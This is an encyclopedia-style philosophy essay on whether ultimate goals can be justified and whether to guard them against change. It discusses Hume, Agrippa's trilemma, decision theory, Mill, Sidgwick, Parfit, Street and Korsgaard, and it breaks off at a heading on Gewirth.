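# Whether ultimate goals can be justified, and whether to bind oneself to them

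## What does it mean to justify a goal, and why does the question not seem to end?

The justification of ultimate goals is a problem in the philosophy of practical reason, which studies reasons for action. People usually defend a goal by pointing to another goal that it serves. Someone might study to pass an exam, and want to pass the exam to become a nurse. This works until she is asked about something she wants for its own sake, where she has no further goal to point to. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether and how anyone can defend such a goal.

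Ultimate goals change over a lifetime, and a person who sees such a change coming can sometimes prevent it, or arrange for her later self to act on her present goals anyway. Does she have good reason to do either if she cannot prove that those goals are worth having? This practical question belongs to decision theory (the formal study of choice) as much as to ethics.

### Kinds of goal

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) distinguishes types of goals using the example of a person who wakes up wanting to go for a two-mile run. She may want to run just for the sake of running, which makes the run a final goal (also called an "ultimate goal" or "end in itself"). She may want to run because she wants to be healthy, which makes the run an instrumental goal, a means to something else. Or she may want some aerobic exercise. Schmidtz calls the run a constitutive goal in this case, because it is itself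 the exercise she wants rather than a means of bringing it about later.

These labels can overlap, since she may love running and also want the health benefits. They differ in how someone would criticise the goal. If running turns out to be bad for her heart, it no longer makes sense as a means to health. If she wants aerobic exercise, a stationary bicycle might provide it with less damage to her knees. But if she wants to run for its own sake, neither criticism applies, because both judge running by how well it serves some further goal.

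Explaining how someone came to have a goal is different from justifying it. Someone may love running because her father took her along when she was six, but she could know this and still wonder whether running is worth her mornings. The original cause of a goal can also differ from the present motive for pursuing it. Schmidtz gives the example that he may have nurtured a taste for writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but may now write because he loves it, and continue after he retires.

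Justifying a goal also takes more than a fact in its favour. Spielthenner (2016), in *Justifying Practical Reasons*, discusses smokers who lived before anyone knew that cigarettes cause cancer. Some philosophers hold that these smokers had a good reason to quit without knowing it. Spielthenner allows that way of talking, but points out that a smoker who quit could not have justified the decision by a danger he had no grounds to believe in. On this account, having a justification means having grounds of one's own, and those grounds must cover the goal as well as the means. A climber who wants to reach a peak, and has good evidence that the eastern route leads there, still has no justification for taking that route unless she has a reason to prefer the peak to the glacial lake on the southern one. Whatever reason she gives for that preference will in turn invite the question of what justifies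 it.

### Where the questions stop

The best-known statement of this problem is by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his second *Enquiry*. Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful, but he can never give a reason why he hates pain. He may also say that he needs health for his work, that he works for money, and that he wants money as a means to pleasure. Hume thinks it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond pleasure. He argues that one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, so something must be desirable on its own account, because it agrees with human feeling. On his view, reason can show people which means lead to which ends, but it cannot account for their ultimate ends.

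This passage makes two claims without separating them. The first is that the hatred of pain has no further motive, which is close to a psychological observation and probably true of most people. The second is that nothing could count in favour of avoiding pain, and the chain of questions does not establish that. The man might reply that pain is bad, which is not obviously another goal. Hume has other arguments against that reply (he thinks we find no such property in the world by reasoning), but they do not come from the chain of questions.

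Some two thousand years earlier, Aristotle had argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the chain must stop somewhere. He writes that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". On this view, a means gets its appeal from what it leads to. Bridle-making matters because it serves riding, and riding matters to a cavalryman because it serves victory. If nothing in the chain had appeal of its own, none of it would have any appeal.

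This argument shows at most that each chain ends somewhere, and leaves open whether all chains end in the same place. Aristotle goes on to identify a single chief good, happiness, which he says people choose only for itself, whereas they choose honour and pleasure both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. But he needs further premises to reach that conclusion, and he allows in passing that there might be several final ends. The argument also doesn't show that any stopping point is worth wanting, so a pessimist could accept every step and still conclude that desire is empty.

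### Agrippa's trilemma

The same difficulty applies to beliefs as well as goals. *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, the main surviving handbook of ancient Greek scepticism, lists five "modes", or patterns of challenge, that lead people to suspend judgement. One starts from disagreement: when people dispute a matter, whoever takes a side owes a reason. People disagree about goals too, and Aristotle remarks that even the same man identifies happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Three further modes hold that giving a reason leads to one of three problems: each reason needs another without end, the reasons go round in a circle, or the speaker stops at an unproved assumption. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after the sceptic with whom they associate the modes.

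The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* reconstructs the trilemma as an argument about beliefs. Carried over to goals, it runs roughly like this:

1. If a goal has a justification, then either it gets that justification from some further reason or it needs no further reason.
2. No goal is exempt from needing a further reason.
3. So any justified goal rests on a chain of reasons, and the chain is endless, or circular, or ends in something unjustified.
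4. An endless chain justifies nothing, and neither does a circle or a chain with an unjustified end.
5. So no goal has a justification.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that some goals are justified has to reject a premise. In *Foundationalism and the Metaphysics of Practical Reasons*, White gives the example of bringing his grandmother tea because he wants to keep her happy. Someone asks whether that desire is worth acting on. The same doubt can arise about any answer he gives, and if nothing ends the series of doubts, then nothing gives anyone a reason to act. White thinks that most modern theories of reasons for action disagree about whether a desire, a value or an ordinary fact (such as his having promised his parents) ends the series.

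Hume's man ends up at an unsupported stop. Sextus makes two complaints about such stops that also apply to goals. First, if one speaker may assume something without proof, another has an equal right to assume the opposite, so the man who stops at avoiding pain has no answer to an ascetic who stops at enduring it. Second, if stopping without a reason is acceptable, it is unclear why anyone should go through the earlier steps, since the man could have said at the outset that he just wants to exercise.

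Goals can also form a circle. Suppose a runner runs to stay healthy and wants to be healthy so that she can run. Each goal really is a means to the other, and many people live this way, working to eat and eating to work. But this doesn't explain why she should pursue either goal at all. Some philosophers reply that goals in a large enough web can support one another in a way that two goals in a loop cannot.

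The endless chain has received the least attention of the replies to the trilemma, according to the Stanford entry, even for beliefs, where its defenders call themselves infinitists. They hold that no reason may repeat the claim it supports, and that no reason is sufficiently justified until a further reason backs it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*. The obvious objection is that nobody has infinitely many beliefs. Infinitists answer that a person only needs to have further reasons available when someone asks for them.

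The position looks worse for goals, because of Aristotle's point. A person who wanted everything only as a means to something else would have nothing she was trying to reach, however many further means she could name. But Aristotle's argument is about an endless chain of goals, each wanted for the sake of the next. It leaves room for a goal that someone wants for its own sake and can defend with an endless supply of considerations that are not themselves goals. Few people have tried to say what those considerations would be.

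### Three ways to presuppose a goal

Critics often dismiss a defence of an ultimate goal by saying that it presupposes the goal. This objection can mean at least three different things, and it may apply to an argument in one sense but not in another.

The crudest mistake in justifying a goal is to use the goal as a premise, as in "pleasure is worth pursuing, therefore one ought to pursue pleasure." A circular argument can also have more steps, which makes it harder to spot. Hume accuses philosophers who derive morality from reason alone of arguing this way. They judge actions by comparing them with a rule of right, he says, and then work out the rule by examining the moral relations of actions.

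An argument for a goal can leave that goal out of its premises and still need a listener who already shares it. For example, the premise that it is shameful to mock a prisoner does not mention the goal of living justly, but a person who cared nothing for justice would probably not grant it. Aristotle says that his own lectures on what is noble and just require listeners who were brought up in good habits, because they have the starting points, or can easily get them, and do not need the reason for them at the beginning. Whether needing such listeners is a defect depends on what the argument is for. It may work well for helping decent people understand what they care about and still be useless for persuading someone who does not care.

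Lastly, someone can argue for a goal by using that same goal as the standard for judging it. The clearest model comes from the problem of induction, Hume's puzzle about why anyone should expect future cases to resemble past ones. Suppose someone answers that induction will go on working because it has worked so far. A doubter could accept the premise, which only records past successes, but the step from that record to the future is itself an induction. The Stanford entry notes that some philosophers see nothing wrong with this kind of circularity.

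The counterpart for goals would be a person who asks which ultimate goal people ought to have, judges each candidate by the happiness that would follow if people adopted it, and finds that maximising happiness does best. Her premises are ordinary psychological facts, and she uses happiness only as the measure. The test is not trivial, since people who pursue happiness directly may end up with less of it, in which case the goal would fail. But a miser who judged goals by the money they bring in could likewise find that avarice passes. Passing one's own test therefore looks like weak support for a goal, though perhaps better than failing it.

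### Decision theory and changing preferences

Decision theorists mostly stay out of this dispute. They take an agent's preferences as given and work out what it would be rational for the agent to do. Their main tool is the utility function, a numerical scale that ranks outcomes by how strongly the agent prefers them. Say that the runner assigns 10 to a run in dry weather, 0 to staying in bed and −5 to a run in the rain. If the chance of rain is 40 per cent, the expected utility of going out is the average of the two running outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

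0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

That is more than 0, so she should go. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary (doubling every number would not change the decision), and the numbers measure how much she wants each outcome, not whether she is right to want it.

The theory does require consistent preferences. If she prefers running to cycling and cycling to swimming, she should prefer running to swimming. Beyond such conditions, it allows almost any preference. Spielthenner quotes the economist Maurice Allais as holding that ends are completely arbitrary, and Schmidtz quotes a textbook that says decision theory draws no distinction between the goals of being a sadist, making a million dollars and being a missionary. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter on this model of rationality, concludes that the model leaves no room for rational criticism or justification of people's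 ends. Schmidtz thinks that this gap can be filled, and that people can rationally choose a final goal to meet an earlier need for some settled goal or other.

Preferences also change, and decision theorists distinguish two kinds of change that can look the same from outside. Suppose a new forecast raises the chance of rain to 80 per cent. The expected utility of going out falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2, and the runner stays in bed. She wants what she wanted before but has learned something about how to get it. Now suppose the forecast stays at 40 per cent, but she has come to dislike running, so that even a dry run is worth −1 to her. She stays in bed again, and no forecast would get her up. This is a fundamental preference change, because what she wants for its own sake is different. The standard theory has a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence but no matching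 rule for revising the utility function.

Some theorists doubt that a person's fundamental goals ever change. Perhaps the runner only ever wanted to feel well, and has discovered that running no longer makes her feel well. One can redescribe many cases this way by positing a deep enough goal that stays fixed. The redescription becomes less convincing when the person has learned nothing new but cares about different things than she did ten years ago.

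If fundamental changes do happen, the regress is also a practical problem. Sextus could recommend suspending judgement about a belief that nobody can prove, but an agent cannot suspend her goals while she decides what to do. If the runner is offered a job that she can tell will leave her indifferent to running within a year, accepting it means letting the goal go, and declining it because of the running means protecting the goal. She cannot prove that running is worthwhile, but she cannot prove the worth of whatever will replace it either, so the lack of proof does not settle her choice.

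Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, argues that if some desires give people reasons to act, as Hume's followers hold, then those desires also give people reasons concerning the desires themselves. That might give a runner a reason to protect her love of running, though a critic could object that she would be using the goal to justify itself. She still has to choose, including whether to pre-commit by restricting her later options so that she will run even if she no longer cares about it.

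## Can some goals be justified with no further reason behind them?

Many philosophers reject the trilemma's premise that every goal needs a further reason. They think a chain of reasons can end at a goal without ending arbitrarily. They must then explain why happiness, or the avoidance of pain, is a better place to stop than the ascetic's goal of enduring pain.

### Mill's "proof"

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), concedes that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense of the word. He then argues that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, roughly like this:

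1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.
2. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
3. Each person desires his or her own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. The general happiness is therefore a good to all people taken together.
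5. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the parts of happiness.
6. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

The usual objection, which G. E. Moore made famous in 1903, is to step 2. Seeing a thing proves that it is visible, because "visible" means "able to be seen." But Mill needs "desirable" to mean "worth desiring," not just "able to be desired," and people often desire things that are not worth desiring. For example, a man's longing for revenge shows that revenge can be desired, but not that it is worth having.

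A more charitable reading is that Mill offers evidence and not proof. He calls desire the "sole evidence" of desirability, and his first chapter describes a larger sense of "proof" that covers any considerations that can lead a thinking person to accept or reject a doctrine. On this reading, desire can mislead people about value as eyesight can mislead them about colour, but without desire they would have no evidence of value. *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons* (Tanyi, 2017) discusses Peter Railton's modern version of this idea. Railton thinks that people rightly trust their desires by default, as they trust their senses and memory, because the function of desires is to detect what is valuable. Tanyi replies that a desire supplies only an apparent reason until the person decides in its favour, and that she can then ask what justifies the decision.

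The comparison with eyesight also has a weakness. People can touch or measure what they see to find out whether their eyes have misled them, but they can check a desire only against other desires and judgements of value. Mill's evidence is probably better than nothing, especially for things that almost everyone wants after trying them. But the desire for revenge is also very common, so the fact that many people want something doesn't prove that it is good.

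The later steps also have problems. If Ann's happiness is a good to Ann and Ben's is a good to Ben, it does not follow that Ann has any reason to care about Ben's. Mill explained in a letter that he meant only that the separate goods add up to a larger one. But this assumes that each person's happiness is good from everyone's point of view, which is not part of step 3.

In step 5, Mill has to account for people who want virtue, money or fame for its own sake. He says that they first wanted these things as means, then came by association to want them in themselves, and that the things thus became part of their happiness, as money is part of a miser's. Mill presents this as a question of fact that self-observation can settle. Yet he also says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, and if so, it's hard to see what observation could count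 against him.

Mill starts from facts about what people desire, so he avoids the mistake of using his goal as a premise. But his argument works only for people who already share the goal. He admits that if people did not already treat happiness as an end, nothing could convince them that it was one.

### Sidgwick's tests for self-evidence

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the next generation, did not want to infer value from desire. In *Methods of Ethics*, he warns that people tend to call whatever they desire "desirable". He thought instead that some principles are self-evident, meaning that a person who understands them can see they are true without deriving them from anything else. Since many false claims also seem obvious, he sets four conditions that a principle must at least come close to meeting.

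For Sidgwick, the terms of a self-evident principle must be clear and precise. The principle must still seem evident after careful reflection, which is meant to exclude claims that seem evident only because of strong feeling or habit. Most people can tell at a glance what is polite, Sidgwick points out, but on reflection they find that the rule's only authority is custom. The principle must also be consistent with everything else one accepts as self-evident. Finally, other people must not deny it if one has no more reason to suspect them of error than oneself. If they do, Sidgwick thinks that comparing the two judgements should leave one neutral, at least for a time.

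Sidgwick finds that most of everyday morality is not self-evident. "I ought to keep my promises" does not seem self-evident to him, however true it may be, and he thinks it needs a justification. But he finds it self-evident that one ought not to prefer a smaller present good to a greater future good, or one's own smaller good to the greater good of someone else. He compares these principles to the axiom that if one adds equals to equals, the sums are equal. The principle about time is an early statement of temporal neutrality. It allows someone to prefer a present good because it is more certain, but not just because it comes sooner.

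Both principles are about how to spread one's concern over times and people, and neither establishes what is good. Sidgwick himself says that the principle about time has no logical connection with the claim that pleasure is the only ultimate good. So a reader who accepts both principles still needs another argument for taking happiness, or anything else, as an ultimate goal.

The tests are also hard to pass. Egoists deny that they must weigh a stranger's good equally with their own, and they may have thought about it as carefully as Sidgwick did. He also had trouble with consistency, because by the end of the book he thinks it reasonable both to pursue one's own greatest happiness and to pursue everyone's, and he cannot show that the two never conflict. A principle could meet all four conditions and still be false, since the conditions only filter out common sources of error.

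Someone who sees that a principle is true without any argument cannot be using it as a premise in its own defence. But Sidgwick also needs his listener to see that it is true. *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879) addresses this by distinguishing what comes first in logic from what comes first in a particular person's mind. A principle may need no proof, even though a person needs some reasoning to reach it from things he already accepts. For example, a man who thinks it foolish to ruin next year for the sake of tonight might come to recognise the general principle about time in that judgement. This doesn't help with a listener who accepts no judgement closely related to the principle.

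Scholars disagree about how much Sidgwick relied on self-evidence. According to *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton 2010), John Rawls reads Sidgwick as defending utilitarianism by arguing that it fits common-sense morality well, while Peter Singer reads him as relying on self-evident propositions.

### Parfit and future Tuesdays

Hume claimed that a man could give no reason why he hates pain. Derek Parfit would say that the man has an obvious reason, which is what pain feels like. This fact about pain could support the goal of avoiding it without appeal to any further goal.

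Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, contrasts this view with theories on which all practical reasons come from desires. On one such theory, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it might help to fulfil one of her present desires. On another, she has a reason if and only if she would be motivated to do it if she knew the relevant facts and deliberated about them. Parfit thinks no reasons come from desires. If an aim is worth achieving, the facts that make it worth achieving give a person reason to want it and to pursue it, and she would have that reason even if she did not want it. Desires matter only indirectly, for example because fulfilling one may be pleasant or frustrating it may be distressing.

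The two kinds of theory mostly agree in practice, since people mostly want things that are worth having. To show where they differ, Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he does not care at all about any on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slightly painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one in pain, and he has no superstitions about Tuesdays.

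If the man has no other desire that the agony would frustrate, he has no present desire that gives him a reason to avoid it. More information would not give him one, since he already knows the facts. So on both desire-based theories he has no reason to choose Wednesday. Parfit thinks that he clearly does have a reason, and that these theories must therefore be wrong.

Sharon Street defends the man. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, explains that Street distinguishes two readings of the case. The man might be indifferent only to future Tuesdays, so that his preferences change at midnight and he then regrets having scheduled the operation. His earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones deliberately making the Tuesday self suffer. This would explain why something seems wrong with him, without appealing to a fact about the value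 of Tuesday pain. Alternatively, he might stay indifferent when Tuesday arrives. Street thinks that such a man, if he is fully consistent, is very unusual but makes no mistake by his own standards, and that there are no other standards by which he could be making one.

It is not clear what the consistent man feels, though. If he doesn't mind the sensation at all, it may not be agony, and then Parfit need not say that he should avoid it. Chappell argues for a third reading. One possibility is that he hates the sensation while he has it, as anyone would, but still judges that it doesn't matter because it is Tuesday. Parfit can say that this man has a reason to avoid the pain whatever he judges. Street can answer that the reason has no basis in the man's considered outlook. They disagree about whether his judgement ultimately determines what matters to him, and the example alone probably cannot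 settle that.

Parfit cites only what pain is like and does not assume the goal of avoiding it. But his claim that what pain is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it will convince only those who already see pain that way, so he too needs a listener who shares his starting point.

### Evolution and the sense that something is obvious

Street also has a general argument against relying on what seems obvious about value. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she directs it at realists, who hold that truths about value are independent of what anyone values. She starts from the premise that natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value. Parents who cared whether their children survived left more descendants than parents who did not, so, unsurprisingly, most people think they have reason to look after their children. She then asks realists how this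 influence relates to the independent truths.

They might answer that the way selection shaped people's values had nothing to do with which values are correct. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had ended up with the correct ones. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

Realists might instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect truths about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, valuing their children led people to feed and protect them, which helped those people reproduce whether or not their value judgement was true.

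Sidgwick claimed that no theory about the origin of his axioms had discredited them by showing that their causes tended to make them false. Street needs to show only that the causes would have produced the same convictions whether they were true or false. Her argument may apply to some convictions more than others. Selection would obviously favour a dislike of pain, but it is less clear why it would favour the belief that a stranger's good counts as much as one's own.

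In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) defends realists against Street's dilemma by considering two cases. If pain is usually bad, then evolution has led people to a true belief by disposing them to dislike pain and judge it bad, and realists can explain why the belief matches the truth without saying that anyone evolved a power to detect value. If pain is not usually bad, then evolution has misled people about it, and realists should accept that. He concludes that in both cases the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about knowledge that realists already had.

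This reply doesn't show which case we are in. If a realist argues that evolution was a good guide because pain is bad, she is using her belief about pain to defend the process that gave her the belief. This is like judging a goal by its own standard. Skarsaune can accept this, since he claims only that Street has not made the realist's position worse.

Another common response is that Street's argument would undermine too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a 2011 course handout, sets it out. Evolution also shaped people's sense of what counts as a reason to believe something, so if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief. Many people find it hard to accept that what they have reason to believe depends on their own attitudes. I think this response makes Street's conclusion harder to accept,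 but it doesn't explain how anyone could know that pain is bad.

### Reasons that start from what the agent already wants

Perhaps the chain of reasons ends in a person's own motives. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach a motive to do it by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. He called such reasons internal, and denied that there are external reasons, which would hold whatever her motives were. Parfit's second desire-based theory is close to this view. Williams used the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insist that he must join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about could lead him to join, then on Williams's view he has no reason to, even if his family insist that he does.

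Williams's main argument is that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts on it. If Owen joined the army for family honour, some motive of his would be part of the explanation. If he has no such motive, and couldn't reach one by thinking more clearly, it's unclear what his family mean when they say he has a reason to join, other than that they want him to. Parfit would reply that reasons and motives are different things. A person can have a reason that he doesn't notice, or notices and ignores, and it would explain his action if he responded to it properly.

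The German philosopher Hartmut Kliemt holds a related thesis, that anyone who justifies a norm must start from the aims or values of the person he is addressing. Kliemt allows that a norm can apply to people whatever their desires. "Keep your promises" applies to everyone, but one can justify it to a particular person by showing that she benefits if people generally follow it. Lahno (2009), in *Hypothetical Justifications*, rejects Kliemt's thesis for morality.

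Lahno objects that this is not enough. The person may benefit most if everyone else keeps their promises and she breaks hers. She then has a reason to want the norm to exist but no reason to follow it, so whoever justified it to her still has no claim on her to keep her word. Lahno thinks a moral justification has to support such a claim.

Lahno also asks what justifies starting from people's aims. Suppose the underlying norm is that everyone should do whatever best serves their own aims. This norm applies even to people who think morality limits how they may pursue their aims, so it does not itself depend on given aims. Defending it by saying that following it serves one's aims is circular. The fact that people usually pursue their aims does not justify it either, because wanting to do something is different in kind from being obliged to do it. The norm would also give someone who simply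 enjoys tormenting another person a justification for doing so. He believes that some justifications do not depend on given aims, but admits that he has no conclusive argument for this.

Spielthenner doubts that a preference can justify even an ordinary choice without further support. He imagines someone who knows that as soon as he acts to get what he prefers, he will come to prefer the alternative. This person seems to have no reason to pursue his present preference. Someone who thinks reasons come from desires could reply that later desires count as well as present ones, but would then have to say how much weight each gets.

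Lahno's complaint about claims on other people matters less for a runner who wonders whether running is worth her time, because she isn't demanding that anyone else run. But she can't answer her question by starting from her aims if running is one of them. Williams and Kliemt openly rely on the agent's sharing some goal. They can therefore defend one goal by appeal to others, but for an aim that rests on nothing else, they could only use the aim itself as a premise.

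### Korsgaard's objection and Carroll's tortoise

Christine Korsgaard thinks realists stop the chain of reasons too early. Suppose an agent learns that she has a reason to do something, and that this is simply a fact. Korsgaard says the agent can still ask why she should care about that fact. Her question could just mean that the fact doesn't move her, which would not be a serious problem, since a good reason can fail to move someone who is depressed or stubborn. Tanyi thinks the more interesting version of the question is about justification. Even if the agent feels moved to act, she may not see why she should go along with the feeling.

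Korsgaard's main example is the instrumental principle, which says roughly that people have reason to take the means to their ends. Suppose a realist calls this an independent fact and someone asks why she should apply it. The realist might answer that she has the end of doing what she has reason to do, and that taking the means to her ends serves that end. But this gives her a reason to apply the principle only if she already has reason to take the means to her ends, which is the principle in question.

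According to Tanyi, the realist Ralph Wedgwood replies that someone who knows what she should do has nothing sensible left to ask, because her question would amount to "Should I do what I should do?" Parfit, also a realist, thinks that Korsgaard's question does not arise for some principles. Korsgaard regards this reply as a refusal to answer.

I think the realists are right about an agent who really accepts that she has a reason. But the ascetic doesn't accept that he has a reason to avoid pain. He can sensibly ask whether he has one, and to answer him, realists have to appeal again to what seems self-evident.

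If Korsgaard's question is a good objection to Parfit, it also seems to be a good objection to those who ground reasons in desires. Tanyi points out that one can ask it about desires as easily as about independent facts. Why should I care that something would satisfy my desires? Donald Hubin replies that the desires on which reasons rest are brute facts, and compares them to the ultimate rule that courts use to decide which laws are valid. Nobody can sensibly ask whether that rule is legally valid, but Tanyi notes that people can ask whether they should follow it.

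The demand for a further reason might even defeat logic. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. But he refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise still refuses the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise linking all three to it, and so on forever.

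Philosophers still accept the original argument as valid. The lesson they usually draw is that adding a rule of inference as a premise cannot replace using it, because a person has to use the rule to draw any conclusion from her premises. Railton applies this to the instrumental principle. If someone never takes the means to her ends, giving her the further end of doing so won't help. Korsgaard uses the same parallel to argue that practical principles cannot just be facts that people learn and then apply, and she looks for their source in what it takes to act at all.

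James Dreier's version, as Tanyi describes it, gives the instrumental principle a special status. He thinks people follow other rules because they want to and they take the means to what they want. If they also needed a desire to apply the instrumental principle, there would always be another question to answer, and nothing would count as a reason for them. Some philosophers deny that every other rule depends on the principle in this way.

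Even if Dreier is right, his argument exempts very few principles from needing a further reason. Perhaps nobody can reason about what to do without taking means to ends, just as nobody can reason about triangles without drawing inferences. But the ascetic plans his fasts competently, and Parfit's man schedules his operations carefully. Both can deliberate well without the goals that other people think they should have, so the comparison with logic doesn't show that pursuing happiness or avoiding pain needs no further reason.

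White questions an assumption that most of these philosophers share, that whatever ends a series of questions must do so because of the kind of thing it is. He suggests that a particular fact, value or attitude might end one series because of the surrounding circumstances. "I promised my parents" may be all the reason a grandson needs to give for making tea, even if promises do not always end the questions. This seems right about most everyday questions. It helps less with the runner's decision about whether to take a job that will end her love of running, because her circumstances raised the question.

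## Does being an agent commit one to some goals?

Some philosophers think that anyone who acts is committed to at least one goal. The ascetic and the man who avoids pain want different things, but both choose ends and work towards them. If choosing ends committed everyone to some particular goal, the ascetic could not reject it by claiming to start from different assumptions. Nobody could persuade a person who did not share the goal, but such a person would not be acting or asking for a justification.

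### Korsgaard's regress argument

Korsgaard, who rejects realism, finds a commitment of this kind in the ethics of Immanuel Kant. Kant held that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. On Korsgaard's reading, "humanity" is the capacity to choose ends by reason. Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, reconstructs her defence of this principle, which runs roughly like this:

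1. Anyone who pursues an end takes it to be objectively good.
2. Nothing is objectively good independently of rational beings, so the goodness of an ordinary end depends on some condition.
3. If an agent traces the conditions back, she arrives at her own capacity for rational choice, which she must take to be good unconditionally.
4. So anyone who pursues an end must value her own capacity for rational choice.
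5. She values it as a capacity for rational choice and not as hers in particular, so consistency requires her to value it in everyone.

In the technical sense used here, an end is "objectively good" if it is good unconditionally or good on a condition that is met. Kahn's example is a decision to eat a piece of chocolate. The chocolate is worth eating only if one wants it. But satisfying a want isn't always good, since someone with gout may want red meat that will make him miserable. So the goodness of the chocolate also depends on its contributing to one's happiness. Korsgaard thinks happiness is good only if one deserves it, which requires a good will. She ends the series of conditions with the good will, which she thinks is just the capacity for rational choice working as it should.

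Korsgaard supports the first premise by arguing that people who act take themselves to be guided by reason, and so suppose that their goals are worth pursuing. She supports the second by arguing that even if some things were good independently of us, we could not detect that they were.

Parfit would reject the second premise, since he thinks pain is bad because of what it is like, whatever anyone chooses. A utilitarian could reject the third and stop at happiness, denying that happiness is good only when deserved. Also, being a condition of something's value doesn't by itself make a thing valuable. Hunger is part of what makes a meal worth eating, but it doesn't follow that hunger is worth having. Korsgaard needs to show that rational choice gives ends their value in a way that hunger doesn't give meals theirs, and that anything that gives value in this way must itself be valuable.

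### Whether people must think their ends are good

Kahn had attacked the first premise ten years earlier, in *The Guise of the Objectively Good* (2013). He argues that if people always took their ends to be objectively good, there would be no difference between innocent and blameworthy ignorance.

Kahn's example is a patient who is allergic to penicillin. The doctor prescribes it without taking a medical history because he can't be bothered. Cecilia, a friend of the patient who knows nothing about medicine, carefully gives the patient the pills. Neither knows about the allergy, but only the doctor is to blame. Kahn thinks the natural explanation is that the doctor chose something he knew he had no good reason to choose, such as getting home early instead of treating his patient properly. Korsgaard's premise that everyone takes their ends to be objectively good rules this out. It implies that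 the doctor thought his end was justified, and that he and Cecilia both simply made a mistake about what was good.

Defenders of the premise could say that the doctor is to blame because knowing about allergies is his job. Kahn replies that doctors sometimes have an excuse for not knowing, so the job alone cannot explain the blame. Perhaps the doctor deceived himself into thinking he didn't need to ask. But on Korsgaard's premise he must also have thought that deceiving himself was justified, so the same problem arises again. Or perhaps his mistake is worse because it will affect many other patients, whereas Cecilia's affects one person. Kahn thinks this makes the two mistakes differ only in degree, when they should differ in kind.

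Kahn's explanation works well for a doctor who knows he should ask and doesn't, but less well for one who forgets to ask. People would often blame the forgetful doctor too, though he never chose anything he thought unjustified. So blame for ignorance doesn't always depend on a knowingly bad choice, and a defender of the premise might explain all such blame as blame for failing to take care.

The premise also has trouble with people who seem to act against their own judgement. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius wants to look at some corpses, thinks it shameful to enjoy the sight, and looks anyway. A defender of the premise can say that his real end was to get rid of a nagging desire, and that he thought this end justified. But if a defender can redescribe every case this way, it is hard to see what could count against the premise. Mill's claim that people desire only happiness had the same weakness.

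If people only sometimes take their ends to be objectively good, the argument applies to them only at those times. Kahn suspects that anyone who takes her ends to be objectively good already values everyone's capacity for choice, in which case the argument would require only what she already does.

### From one's own agency to everyone's

If the first four steps succeed, the runner must value her own power to choose, but Korsgaard still has to show why she should value anyone else's. Korsgaard answers that the value the runner places on this power doesn't depend on her liking coffee or having any other incidental trait. That seems right, but she might still value the power because it is hers. She could say that her choosing to run makes running good for her, and that a stranger's choosing to paint makes painting good for the stranger. Mill's argument had a similar gap between Ann's happiness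 and Ben's reasons.

Korsgaard could reply that the runner must take her end to be good from everyone's point of view. Reath notes in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason* that, in much of her work, Korsgaard holds that rationally adopting an end gives every rational agent a reason to bring it about. He adds that she has also suggested a weaker claim, that rationally adopting an end gives it a special status for the agent who adopts it. The stronger claim would help with the fifth step, but it makes the first step much less plausible. Someone who eats a piece of chocolate probably thinks he has reason enough to eat it, but he is unlikely to think that everyone else has a reason to see that he gets it.

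The same problem arises for Korsgaard's recent attempt to extend her argument to animals. She argues that people value their own interest in not suffering simply as sentient beings, so they must value the same interest in animals. Kahn objects that they may value it only as the interest of a rational being. Korsgaard thinks nobody could sincerely claim this. She asks people to imagine that they are about to lose their reason and can decide whether they will be tortured afterwards, and she thinks nobody could honestly say that the torture wouldn't matter. Kahn is less sure, because when he asks his students whether they should fear being tortured after their memories have been wiped, only a handful say yes. This is informal evidence about a slightly different case, but it illustrates how people may care about their own agency under a narrower description than Korsgaard supposes. Consistency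 requires them to treat cases alike only in the respects they care about.

One way to close the gap would be to show that nobody can be an agent alone. In *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, Walden (2018) mentions his argument that agency has social conditions. He says these commit agents to a process of negotiating with one another over what agency is, rather than to any particular behaviour. If he is right, other people matter to the runner's agency from the start, but a commitment to negotiate is much weaker than a commitment to treat everyone as an end.

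### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

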